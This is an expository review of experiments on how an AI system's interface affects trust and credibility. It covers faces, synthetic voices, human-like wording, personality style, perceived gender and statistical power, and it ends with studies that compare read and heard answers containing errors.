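A mismatch between a talking avatar's face and voice can also cause problems. For *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, Gong and Nass (2007) filmed a drama student and took an obviously computer-generated face and a synthetic voice of the time. They paired each face with each voice to make four talking faces, two consistent and two mixed. In their first experiment, 80 students each had an interview with one of these faces, which asked questions such as "What have you done in your life that you feel most guilty about?"

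Students trusted the consistent versions more. Averaged over men and women, trust was 4.96 out of 7 for both the real person and the fully artificial version. It was 4.35 for the human face with a synthetic voice and 4.30 for the synthetic face with a human voice. Making only the face or only the voice of the artificial agent human therefore lowered trust in it.

The students' behaviour fits this account less well. They typed about 18 words per answer to the real person, 11 to the fully artificial face, 11 to the human face with the synthetic voice and 9 to the synthetic face with the human voice. Both mixtures made the students more guarded than the real person did, but only the synthetic face with the human voice drew shorter answers than the fully artificial face.

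Gong and Nass then had 80 other students listen to book reviews of more than 130 words each, a task closer to getting information from an assistant. The mismatch had no detectable effect on how students rated the reviews. They rated reviews read by the human voice higher whichever face went with it, at an average of 6.4 out of 10 against 4.1 for the synthetic voice. They also felt they understood the human voice much better. Current synthetic voices are far clearer, so this disadvantage has probably shrunk.

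Neither experiment included text. The mismatch effect could still explain part of Sun and colleagues' result, since their robot had a natural-sounding voice and a crude body. However, Alipour and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Alimardani and others in which a mismatch between voice and appearance changed how human-like the agent seemed but had no significant effect on trust.

### Does unease lower belief?

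Alipour and colleagues found 53 studies that measured both unease and some form of trust. Of these, 41 tested whether the two were linked, and the results depended on what the researchers measured. Some studies appear in two of the last three columns because they reported more than one kind of effect.

| What the studies measured | Studies that tested the link | Direct effect | Conditional or indirect effect | No effect |
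|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or trustworthiness | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Competence, credibility, acceptance and similar judgements | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intentions, such as following advice or buying | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

People often say they trust an eerie agent less. There is much less evidence for judgements closer to believing an answer, and the only direct effect in the middle row was on whether people accepted an avatar, not on credibility. The review counts studies without comparing effect sizes, and it relies on each research team's interpretation of its own results. In 42 of the 53 studies, participants only looked at pictures, videos or transcripts and did not interact with the agent.

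The reviewers consider Mathur and Reichling (2016) the best evidence for a direct effect. People in the study saw pictures of robot faces and were asked how much of a virtual $100 they would entrust to each one. The amounts showed the same dip as the faces' likeability ratings. But the players had only the face to judge, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a nosebleed can also judge the answer.

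When an agent gives substantial advice, its eeriness seems to matter less. In a 2021 experiment, Dai and MacDorman had 441 people consult a virtual doctor shown at one of five levels of realism. The 3D-animated doctors were eerier than the cartoon and the real person, as the uncanny valley predicts. Yet eeriness had no significant effect on how competent the doctor seemed or on whether people intended to follow the advice. A friendly and attentive manner made more difference. There was no sign that appearance had a large effect on people's intentions, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

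Stein and colleagues came closer to the comparison with text in 2020. They showed 134 people either a text interface or a human-like figure, and described the system behind it as a simple algorithm or a complex AI. People found the human-like figure eeriest when they thought a simple algorithm controlled it. Even so, they were no less willing to use it again, and people rated the human-like figures as more useful than the text interface.

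The results for the hospital avatar support the same conclusion. Participants rated it only 2.1 out of 6 for natural appearance and 1.9 for social presence, but their trust averaged 3.9 for the questions about hip surgery and 4.3 for those about delirium. People can evidently have moderate trust in an avatar that looks artificial, at least when they know its answers come from a hospital.

Unease may also wear off. Paetzel and Castellano (2019) gave a robot a face that 48 people at first found uncomfortable, but their discomfort fell after it introduced itself for two minutes. They then came to see it as more competent as they played a game with it. Age can matter too. When Tu and colleagues (2020) showed robot faces to 255 people, younger and middle-aged adults' trust dipped for the almost-human ones, but people over 60 trusted the faces more as they became more human-like.

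## The view that the interface makes little difference

Several of the experiments on voices and faces found no clear change in trust. People who hold a third view regard this as the normal result. They argue that someone who asks how to stop a nosebleed mainly considers whether the answer is clear, whether it fits what they already know and whether the system seems competent. General attitudes to AI, which people form long before the conversation, matter too. If an avatar and a chat page give the same answer, people should therefore believe them about equally. The weak point in this argument is perceived competence, because a face can change it, as the celebrity avatars did.

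A text-only experiment by Lew and Walther (2023) fits this view. They varied how closely an online shop's chat replies followed from what the customer had said, how quickly the replies arrived, and whether they came from a human or a chatbot. Participants rated fast, relevant replies as the most credible, regardless of the sender. They still found the chatbots less socially attractive than the humans, so liking a speaker less did not necessarily mean finding it less credible.

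### The same texts in three layouts

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, tested the effect of layout with 606 people in July 2023. Each participant read four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two were introductions from Wikipedia articles, and two were written by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. One group saw all four as ChatGPT answers, another as Wikipedia articles and a third as raw text. A text by Wikipedia's editors could therefore appear as a ChatGPT answer, and vice versa.

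Participants rated how well 11 adjectives described each text, from 1 (very poorly) to 5 (very well). The table gives the median ratings.

| Rating | ChatGPT layout | Raw text | Wikipedia layout | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.25 | 4.29 | 4.33 | .998 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | .853 |
| Clarity | 4.50 | 4.42 | 4.42 | .652 |
| Engagement | 3.88 | 3.75 | 3.88 | .455 |

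Reading times and answers to comprehension questions did not differ significantly either. With about 200 people in each group and little variation in their ratings, the true difference in competence ratings is unlikely to be much more than a tenth of a point.

This is good evidence that the layout of a written answer has little effect, but all three versions were written, so the result does not extend to voices or faces. The ChatGPT version was also a still picture. Anderl and colleagues found that a conversational presentation increased credibility, but they used a screen recording of the answer appearing, which may feel more like a conversation. About a quarter of Huschens and colleagues' participants had never used a chatbot of this kind, so the ChatGPT layout may have meant little to them.

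A bigger limitation is that the texts contained no major errors. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which Huschens and colleagues attribute to accurate texts on uncontroversial topics. This left little room for a layout to raise the ratings, although one that made people suspicious could have lowered them. If a layout made readers less careful, the harm would appear only when an answer was wrong.

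Participants in the experiment found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's and read them slightly faster, but their ratings of the two sources' competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The layout did not change how much people believed the text either, so the experiment also gives no support to the idea that content matters more than presentation.

### A warmer tone

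Friendly wording is a stronger human-like cue than a layout. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested such wording on 407 people in the United Kingdom, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Participants read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. They then chatted with an assistant that argued against the experts, using the same prepared points with everyone.

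The warm version praised people's questions ("Great question") and added emojis, while the neutral version did neither. Half of the assistants in each version also explained their points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

Participants noticed the warmth, but it had no significant effect on their emotional trust in the assistant or their trust in its competence. Their own habits and personalities predicted trust better. Frequent chatbot users trusted the assistant more, as did agreeable and conscientious people, while those who said they knew more about AI had less trust in its competence. Frequent use may result from trust as well as cause it, but the pattern fits the idea that much of people's trust in an assistant forms before they use it.

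The tone did affect persuasion. Yazan and colleagues measured how far participants' confidence in the experts, rated from 0 to 100, fell during the chat. When the assistant did not mention the participant's background, confidence fell about 7 points less with a warm tone than with a neutral one. The warm assistant's praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or its emojis may have made it seem less competent, though the researchers did not test either explanation. The warm tone had no such disadvantage when the assistant mentioned the participant's background.

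People's decisions hardly varied between groups. In each group, 54 to 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The tone's only clear effect was on how confident people felt in the experts. It had no detectable effect on their trust in the assistant or on their decisions.

### Users' attitudes over time

If people's trust in a conversational AI comes from attitudes they already hold, their general view of AI should predict how credible they find it. In *Tool or social actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) examined this by surveying active users of conversational AI. They analysed four rounds of questions (waves), with 618 people in the first and 485 in the fourth. Participants reported whether they saw the AI as a tool or as a social actor, whether they mainly used text or voice, and how credible they found it.

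Within each wave, people who saw the AI as more of a social actor tended to enjoy using it more and find it more intelligent. People who enjoyed it more and found it more intelligent also rated it as more credible. In the first wave, social presence similarly linked seeing the AI as a social actor to credibility. Klein and Utz found no such indirect link between credibility and whether people used voice or text.

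The survey supports the view that attitudes matter more than the channel, but the participants had chosen the channel themselves. Someone who uses voice to set timers and text to ask about symptoms would be judging the AI on different tasks. The survey also concerned the credibility of AI systems in general, so it can't show whether people would believe a particular answer more if they heard it rather than read it.

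The links within each wave come from comparing different people. Suppose Anna sees her assistant as a companion and rates its credibility at 6 out of 7, while Ben sees his as a tool and gives it 4. This does not show that Ben would find his assistant more credible if he began to see it as a companion. Anna may be more enthusiastic about technology, which would raise all her ratings.

Klein and Utz therefore used a statistical model that separates people's usual levels from their changes over time, so that Ben is compared only with himself. If he sees the assistant as more of a companion than usual in one wave, the model tests whether he later enjoys it more than usual and then finds it more credible than usual. The results did not support this sequence.

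One explanation is that the original links came from lasting differences between people like Anna and Ben. But a change of attitude could also affect credibility within days and fade before the next round of questions. The survey was part of a project with six rounds in a year, according to the conference programme for a talk by Klein and Utz, so the rounds were probably about two months apart. Or too few people may have changed their minds for the model to detect an effect. The result weakens the case that seeing an AI as a social actor makes people believe it more, but does not rule out that effect.

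### Talking to an older self

In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 US adults aged 18 to 40 to a text, voice or face interface. Participants described their lives and hopes and uploaded a photograph, which an image model aged by 30 years. They then talked for about seven to ten minutes to an AI version of their older self, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 and drew on invented memories of the years in between.

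The study had four groups of 23 participants. The first group typed to the older self, the second spoke with it and heard it reply in a clone of their own voice, and the third spoke with an avatar that had the cloned voice and a moving, aged face. The control group talked to a chatbot with a neutral synthetic voice and no personal history.

All three older selves made people feel more connected to their future than the control did, with no significant differences between the three. Ratings of trust (p = .711) and persuasiveness (p = .199) did not differ significantly across the four groups. Text had the highest average rating for realism (5.71), followed by the voice (5.55), the avatar (5.41) and the control (4.60). However, people in the text group also saw the aged portrait, so every version included a face.

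As a rough check on these null results, the reported statistics imply that differences between the groups account for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in trust and 5 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. With four groups of this size, chance alone would produce about 3 per cent on average. There is no sign of an effect on trust, but the result for persuasiveness is less clear.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling the conversation feels matters more than its form. Their evidence is that people who found the older self more persuasive also gained more from the conversation, with a correlation of 0.39. That correlation has the same weakness as the one between human-likeness and trust. They also argue that the quality of the language model matters more than the interface. To support this, they compared four models in conversations with five simulated participants and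 had another language model, rather than people, score the results.

The interface affected what people talked about. Careers and business took up 53 per cent of messages in the text group, while life and the future was the most common theme with the voice and the avatar. Because the conversations differed, equal trust ratings don't show that people would trust the same answer equally from text, a voice or an avatar.

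### How much a small experiment can miss

The chance that an experiment will detect a real effect is its statistical power. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For two groups with *n* people each, and the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly:

*d = 2.8 × √(2 / n)*

The square root is the approximate standard error of *d*, or how much the measured effect would typically vary between repetitions of the experiment. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the estimate to pass the threshold four times out of five.

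With 23 people in each group, the formula gives 2.8 × √(2/23) = 0.83, which a small-sample correction raises to 0.84. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, that is about one point. If the true effect were *d* = 0.25, an experiment of this size would miss it about seven times out of eight.

The table applies the same calculation to the three experiments. Yazan and colleagues had 407 participants, but their comparison of warm and neutral assistants that did not mention people's backgrounds had only about 100 in each group.

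| Experiment | People per group | Smallest *d* with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting *d* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | 23 | 0.84 | 13% |
| Yazan and colleagues | About 100 | 0.40 | 42% |
| Huschens and colleagues | About 200 | 0.28 | 70% |

Albrecht and colleagues can therefore rule out a very large effect of the avatar on trust, but not a modest one. They acknowledge that their sample was large enough to detect only medium to large effects. The null result for warmth is also compatible with a modest effect. The neutral assistant that did not mention people's backgrounds scored 5.09 for trust in its competence, while the other three scored between 4.79 and 4.87. Gaps of 0.2 or 0.3 points often go undetected with groups of 100.

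*Believing Anthropomorphism* found that the voice had no significant effect on overall trustworthiness. The study had more than a thousand people in each half, enough to detect a *d* of about 0.12, so its null result is more informative than one from a smaller study.

Researchers can also use an equivalence test to check directly whether an interface makes little difference. They decide the largest effect they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If they set the limit at *d* = 0.25 and the true effect were zero, they would need about 275 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out larger effects.

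### Combining the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can detect effects too small for any one of them to detect. Long before current chatbots, Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) combined 25 studies of interfaces with and without an on-screen character. Adding a face explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in results, and making the character behave more realistically had a smaller effect than adding it.

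An effect that explains 2.5 per cent of the variation is larger than it sounds, since it corresponds to a *d* of about 0.32 with two equal groups. Many experiments are too small to detect a *d* of 0.25, and a single experiment would need about 150 people in each group to detect one of 0.32 reliably. Yee and colleagues' figure also covers outcomes other than credibility, such as memory and task performance. They found larger effects on questionnaires and interviews than on behaviour, so the figure for ratings alone may be higher.

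Newer meta-analyses don't settle the question. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues combined 34 studies comparing robots in the same room as the user with robots that were not physically present. The analysis found no significant differences in how human-like the robots seemed, in social presence or in user engagement, but it did not examine credibility.

*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) found that human-likeness had a stronger effect on trust when the agent acted as a servant than when it worked as the user's partner, and a stronger effect in remote studies than in face-to-face ones. An assistant that answers questions on a phone is both servant-like and remote, so a small average effect across all agents could understate the effect for such assistants.

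*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of 40 publications up to December 2024, gives some support to both sides. Trust was higher among people who found a chatbot useful and easy to use, and among those who saw it as more human-like. However, these are correlations, and combining many of them does not show whether these perceptions increase trust or trust shapes the perceptions.

Researchers also define and measure trust inconsistently, according to *Trust in AI chatbots*, a review of 40 articles (Ng and Zhang, 2025). If some questionnaires mostly measure how much people like a chatbot and others measure how much they believe its answers, combining the results can mislead. For example, if a face made people like a chatbot more but not believe it more, the combined results would show a modest effect on "trust", understating the effect on liking and overstating the effect on belief.

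## Interface complexity: what each added voice, face or movement does

A small average effect across many interfaces could mean that human-like features hardly matter, or that some raise belief while others lower it. To tell which, researchers need to know the effect of each feature separately. Interface complexity has at least four parts, and each could affect belief differently.

One part of interface complexity is the number of channels. An avatar with captions gives the nosebleed advice as sound, moving image and text at once. According to dual coding theory, people process verbal and visual information differently and can benefit from having both. An extra channel should therefore make people more likely to believe the advice if it makes the advice clearer, as a picture of someone pinching their nose would. A waving avatar adds nothing to the advice and may distract people from it.

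Listeners also can't look back at speech as they can at text, so they have to remember details such as whether to lean forwards or backwards. This should make a correct answer less believable because it is harder to follow, but it might make a wrong answer more believable because listeners have less chance to spot the mistake.

The realism of the human cues matters too. A lifelike voice should make people more likely to believe the AI because they feel they are dealing with a person, while a flat, robotic voice may make them less likely to believe it because it keeps reminding them that it is a machine.

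The last part is the effort of operating the interface. People using a smart speaker have to put their question into words, say it clearly and repeat it if the device mishears. This effort doesn't affect whether the answer is right, but users annoyed by it may judge the advice more harshly. Extra effort should therefore make users less likely to believe the advice.

### Adding up the effects

These four parts affect belief in several ways. Human cues raise social presence, which should make people more willing to believe the speaker. Added effort lowers processing fluency, and people tend to treat information that is easy to take in as more likely to be true. Effort may also make people wary and lead them to wonder what the system wants from them. Or it may leave them no attention for checking the answer, so they believe more of what they hear.

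If the paths simply add together, the net effect of a feature is:

*change in belief = gain from social presence − loss from lower fluency − loss from suspicion + gain from less checking*

The table uses invented numbers to show how the result can change sign. Each figure is the change, in points on a seven-point scale, when a voice replaces text.

| Path | Clear voice, short correct answer | Flat voice, long correct answer | Flat voice, long wrong answer |
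|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Lower fluency | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Suspicion | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Less checking | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| **Net change** | **+0.25** | **−0.20** | **+0.10** |

The clear voice raises belief and the flat one lowers it, although both add the same channel. The last column differs from the one before it only in the effect of checking. Failing to check matters little when an answer is correct, because a check would find nothing wrong, but someone who doesn't check a wrong answer may go on believing it. In this example, the flat voice lowers belief in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, so discernment falls by 0.3 points.

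A net effect near zero can therefore be the sum of two large, opposite effects. Researchers can look for these by measuring intermediate effects, as Anderl and colleagues did for social presence and fluency, or by changing one feature at a time.

### Asking for a recipe by text or voice

Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Is voice really persuasive?*, tested several of these steps. In June and July 2020, 450 people in the Netherlands asked a virtual assistant for a dinner recipe. They chose one of three pasta dishes, and the assistant listed eleven ingredients, five of them branded. One group typed and read the replies. Another spoke and heard replies in "Xander", a synthetic young male voice in the Google Chrome browser. A third did the same but also saw a transcript.

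The researchers expected the voice to seem more human than text, and thought this might make people less aware that the assistant was trying to sell them something. They measured this awareness by asking how much people agreed with statements such as "The aim of this virtual assistant is to sell products".

| Measure | Text (203 people) | Voice (113 people) | Voice and transcript (134 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
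| Human-likeness (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 3.59 | 3.84 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.11 | 3.49 | 3.41 |
| Awareness of persuasion (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| Brands recognised afterwards (out of 5) | 2.36 | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| Intention to buy the brands (1 to 7) | 4.19 | 4.21 | 4.30 |

A voice does not always make an assistant seem more human than text does. Ischen and colleagues found that text seemed more human, with a *d* of about 0.42. They suggest that readers had few cues and filled in the gaps themselves, while the synthetic voice made it obvious that the assistant was a machine. Cho and colleagues had found the opposite in 2019.

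The results for effort are less clear. Voice took more effort than text in the full statistical model, but simpler comparisons between pairs of groups showed no significant differences. People who reported more effort were also more aware of the sales attempt. This was surprising because earlier research had found that mentally busy people are less likely to notice such attempts. Ischen and colleagues conclude that a demanding task may make people more alert.

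This is the basis for their claim that voice can raise awareness of persuasion, but the effect is tiny. In their model, voice raised effort by 0.40 points, and each extra point of effort went with 0.12 points more awareness. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Average awareness was 0.26 points lower with voice alone than with text, though this difference was not significant. The effort measure is also ambiguous, because participants rated how much mental effort they had "invested", and a high score could mean that they struggled with the assistant or that they paid close attention.

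The transcript hardly changed the effort people reported, so Ischen and colleagues suspected that the effort came from having to speak to the assistant, not from listening to it. But the transcript greatly improved memory. People who could read the recipe as well as hear it recognised an average of 2.66 of the five brands, compared with 1.61 for those who only heard it. A transcript can apparently make up for the fact that spoken words don't stay available, without making a voice assistant easier to operate.

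In the researchers' model, opposing effects on intention to buy the brands almost cancelled out, leaving average intentions nearly identical for voice and text. People who found the assistant more human-like were keener to buy, and this effect favoured text by 0.32 points. The other effects together favoured voice by almost exactly as much. Most of voice's advantage was a 0.25-point difference that human-likeness, effort and awareness did not explain, and that difference just missed statistical significance. The effect through human-likeness also depends on a correlation between how human-like people found the assistant and how keen they were to buy.

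The groups were also not fully comparable by the end. Ischen and colleagues assigned people at random, but far fewer completed the voice versions, probably because some gave up after having trouble with them. Those who remained in the text group said they were more familiar with virtual assistants. The researchers adjusted for this, but the groups may have differed in other ways. They also did not ask how credible people found the information, so the experiment provides better evidence about the steps that might lead to belief than about belief itself.

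### Better voices and different devices

If Xander's voice reduced human-likeness because it sounded artificial, a more natural voice should increase it. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) reports a test of this with 212 people, who talked to an agent that recommended a camera. One version had improved prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech), which it adjusted to what the user already knew, much as a person might stress the one new fact in a sentence.

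This voice gave people a more positive attitude to the brand than text did. They also found it more human-like and felt that it spoke to them more personally, and these perceptions statistically explained the difference in attitude. Because the quality of the voice can determine whether voice or text does better, knowing only which one an interface uses is not enough to predict its effect. Synthetic voices have improved so much that experiments with older ones probably underestimate the effect of current ones.

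The device that speaks can matter too. Voorveld and Araujo (2020), in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, asked 180 people to imagine getting a recommendation from a smart speaker, from a voice on a smartphone or as text on the phone's screen. Text was the most persuasive. People were most worried about security with the smart speaker, which suggests that some distrust of voice assistants is distrust of a microphone in the home. The researchers also gave some assistants a human name, and people who saw one were less concerned about their own autonomy.

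### Twelve versions of a health counsellor

Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion*, independently varied an on-screen character's movement, voice and drawing style. They recorded a trained health counsellor explaining why people should appoint a health care proxy (someone who makes medical decisions for them if they can't) and turned her performance into the character.

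The character had three levels of movement. At the simplest level, only her lips moved. At the second, software chose her gestures from a ready-made library, as it did for most such characters at the time. At the third, an animator copied the real counsellor's movements by hand. She spoke in either the counsellor's recorded voice or CereProc's synthetic voice Katherine, and she looked either realistic or like a cartoon. Together, these options made twelve versions. Each of the 305 participants talked to one version for about ten minutes, choosing replies from a menu.

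Participants rated how believable, trustworthy, competent, credible, unbiased and expert the information was. The human voice raised average credibility from 5.48 to 5.84 (*d* of about 0.28) and increased trust in the character by a similar amount. Gestures from the library raised credibility from 5.38 with the still figure to 5.86 (*d* of about 0.38). The hand-made animation looked more natural but gave no significant further gain. The drawing style made no significant difference to trust or credibility, but this was a weak test because participants did not find the realistic version more realistic than the cartoon.

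These results support the idea that human cues raise belief, but the character persuaded people most when it did not move. It asked them at the start and end how likely they were to appoint a proxy, on a 10-point scale. Their intention rose by 1.35 points with the still figure, by 0.41 points with the hand-made animation, and not at all with the library gestures. Voice and drawing style had no significant effect.

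The library gestures therefore made the information more credible but less persuasive than the still figure did. Parmar and colleagues suggest that movement distracted people from the details they needed to make a decision, and that the hand-made animation distracted them less because it looked more natural. In the sum above, gestures would add social presence but reduce attention. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test how well people understood the counsellor.

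There are other reasons for caution about the persuasion result. Participants' average intention already started at 7.35, so many had little room to move up. The reported statistics also imply that the persuasion analysis included only about 230 people. Even so, the gap between the still figure and the library gestures was large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. Participants' credibility ratings barely correlated with how far their intentions changed.

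The experiment also shows that people find it hard to judge one feature on its own. Participants rated the character's movements higher when she had a human voice, although the movements were the same. They also thought the synthetic voice sounded better with the hand-made animation. If a company improves only the voice, users may therefore think the face has improved too.

The features rarely changed each other's effects. A human voice improved credibility by about the same amount whichever movements went with it. This conflicts with the view that a face and voice must match in quality, but such combined effects would be difficult to detect with only 19 to 35 people per version.

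### A speaker, a robot and four voices

Haresamudram and colleagues combined four voices with two bodies, a smart speaker and a humanoid robot called Epi with lights in its eyes and mouth. One voice came from the speech generator built into Apple's macOS 12, another from NaturalReader's AI service, and a third was a recording of a real person. The fourth was the same recording with effects added to make it sound robotic. For each body, the researchers used the same video and changed only the voice.

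More than 30 of the 195 people who heard the robotic voice commented that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Among the other three voices, people found the AI-generated and human voices more human-like than Apple's and liked them more, as expected.

But neither voice nor body had a significant effect on trust. The comparison of bodies had nearly 300 people on each side, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.23, so it is better evidence of a small or absent effect than most null results in this field. For the voices, the difference in trust in the agent as a piece of technology came very close to significance (p = .051). Including the unpleasant voice made this difference significant, which fits the idea that a bad voice makes a device seem less dependable.

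The robot was also a poor test of what a body adds, because people rated it as slightly less human-like than the speaker, even though it had a head.

The null result may also have occurred because the assistant succeeded in every video. People who see it book a holiday without trouble have little reason to distrust it, however it sounds. Human-like features might matter more when something goes wrong. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Krantz and others in which people lost trust in a silent robot that made mistakes, but not in a talking one that did. If a voice protects an assistant in this way, tests that include only successful tasks would miss an important effect.

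### Human-like wording

Human-like wording doesn't add a channel, such as a voice or a face, or make an assistant harder to use. Experiments on wording should therefore come closer to separating the effect of human-likeness from the other effects of a more complex interface.

Li, Luximon and Zhang (2023), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism*, compared wording with appearance in a triage agent, which asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to a suitable doctor. Their videos showed a fictional patient using the agent, which had one of three levels of human-like appearance and either human-like or machine-like wording. Human-like wording includes phrases such as "Nice to meet you" and "How are you today?"

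The 103 participants felt more social presence with the human-like wording, averaging 5.41 compared with 4.41. Changing the appearance from the least to the most human-like raised it about half as much, from 4.72 to 5.19. The same people rated the different versions, so they could easily notice what had changed, which may have made the differences larger than they would be in ordinary use.

People who felt more social presence, or found the agent more likeable and friendly, also trusted it more. Like other correlations between human-likeness and trust, these are hard to interpret. The experiment is better evidence that wording can make an agent seem human than that seeming human makes people trust it.

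In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested eight versions of an AI financial adviser on a much larger group of 1,256 people, most of them in the United States. The adviser had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, and was called either "David" or "bot#156". It wrote either in a friendly, chatty style, with dots to show that it was thinking, or in a detached, procedural style. After a guided conversation, it recommended an investment.

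The eight designs explained only 1.6 per cent of the variation in how human-like people found the adviser, and chance alone would produce about 0.6 per cent. Nearly all of the variation was between people who had seen the same design. This is how much each feature changed the average rating on a seven-point scale:

| Feature | Human version | Machine version | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
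| Wording | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Wording had the largest effect, the photograph had a borderline effect, and the name had no effect. An adviser with a human name and photograph but machine-like wording seemed no more human than a fully machine-like one. A company may therefore gain nothing by adding only a name and photograph to a chatbot with machine-like wording.

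None of the three features had a significant effect on trust. Each comparison had more than 600 people per side, so the experiment would probably have detected a *d* of 0.16 or more. Yet people who perceived the adviser as more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues argue that the features affect trust indirectly, through perceived human-likeness. But even if the whole correlation were causal, the wording would raise trust in the adviser's competence by only about 0.07 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.39). The features are too weak to give a designer much control over trust.

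The link between human-likeness and perceived risk also depended on how much participants said they knew about finance. Among those who said they knew a lot, people who found the adviser more human-like thought its recommendation was riskier. Among those who said they knew little, there was no clear direct link, but people who found the adviser more human-like also trusted its competence more, and that trust was associated with seeing less risk. Beginners may therefore be most easily reassured by a human-like adviser, though this too is a correlation.

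### Credible and less credible personalities

Human-like wording can suggest many kinds of person, some more believable than others. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) asked GPT-4 three everyday questions, about landmarks in Iceland, a recipe for garlic lemon spaghetti and the plot of the film *Song of the Sea*. They then had it rewrite each answer in the style of someone high or low in one personality trait. The 190 participants read screenshots of the answers and rated the information's credibility from 1 to 7.

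| Trait | High level | Low level | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (organised, careful) | 5.57 | 3.85 | Yes |
| Agreeableness (kind, cooperative) | 4.83 | 3.81 | Yes |
| Extraversion (outgoing, energetic) | 4.71 | 5.34 | Yes |
| Neuroticism (anxious, tense) | 4.58 | 5.20 | Yes |
| Openness (curious, original) | 4.87 | 5.06 | No |

The differences are far larger than those in the financial-advice experiment, but the answers differed in content as well as personality. The conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141, and the extra words contained useful information. The conscientious recipe gave exact measurements and timings, while the careless one said to boil the spaghetti "'till it's not crunchy". People had good reason to find the conscientious recipe more credible, whatever they thought of the writer. Length itself did not predict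 credibility, but Byeon and colleagues did not separate the effects of the careful tone and the better content.

The results for extraversion are more useful for understanding human-likeness. People tend to like extraverts, so the researchers expected lively, sociable answers to be more credible, but participants found them less credible. A chatty assistant may be pleasant to talk to but seem less serious about the facts. The warm assistant with emojis in Yazan and colleagues' experiment also failed to gain trust. Agreeable wording did better, but participants compared it with a dismissive style that few companies would choose, so it is unclear how much it improves on ordinary wording.

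The anxious answers lost credibility because they added worries and short questions such as "okay?" and "right?". Byeon and colleagues therefore advise designers to avoid wording that suggests uncertainty. That would make answers more believable, but it is bad advice for an assistant that is unsure. Every version gave the same basic facts, so the experiment could not test whether people were right to doubt the anxious ones.

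### The apparent sex of an assistant

A voice, face or name usually makes an assistant seem male or female, and people may then apply stereotypes about what men and women are good at. Videira and DeAndrea (*Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility*, 2026) tested this by having people evaluate male-looking and female-looking assistants that performed stereotypically masculine or feminine tasks. They measured credibility as competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

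Assistants that people saw as very feminine were the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The task made no difference for assistants that people saw as masculine, and people did not prefer female assistants overall. Giving an assistant a very feminine voice may therefore make it more credible on some questions and less credible on others, even if its answers are equally good. This could help explain why experiments on voices have produced conflicting results, since many test only one voice on one kind of task.

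People often imagine a gender for an assistant even when its design gives no clue to one, so plain text doesn't entirely avoid the problem. According to Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025), people typically see ChatGPT as male, but can see it as female when a description emphasises abilities they associate with women, such as emotional support.

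## Whether listeners notice errors that readers catch

Most of the experiments described so far used only accurate answers, so they can't show whether a voice reduces discernment, the gap between people's belief in accurate and inaccurate answers. A voice that raises average belief misleads people if it does so by making wrong answers more believable. To test this, two research teams put errors in some answers and compared how much the errors lowered readers' and listeners' ratings.

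*Hearing or Reading*, co-written by the communication researcher Sonja Utz, describes an answer about appendicitis that listed the most common symptoms and then stated that about 80 per cent of patients do not have the typical symptoms. Readers can look back and see that the two statements contradict each other, but listeners can't.

### The same search results, read and heard

Gaiser and Utz ran two online experiments with people in Germany, 399 in the first and 398 in the second. They first submitted the paper in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. They told participants the answers came from "Yoursearch", supposedly a new search engine or a new smart speaker. Readers saw each answer as a short search result, and listeners played a recording of the same words in the voice of Amazon's Alexa.

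Two of the six answers were about health, two gave facts such as the number of bones in the body, and two explained what to do in a particular situation. One answer in each pair was accurate and the other contained false information. For example, the advice on nosebleeds was correct, while the advice on meeting a wolf included feeding it.

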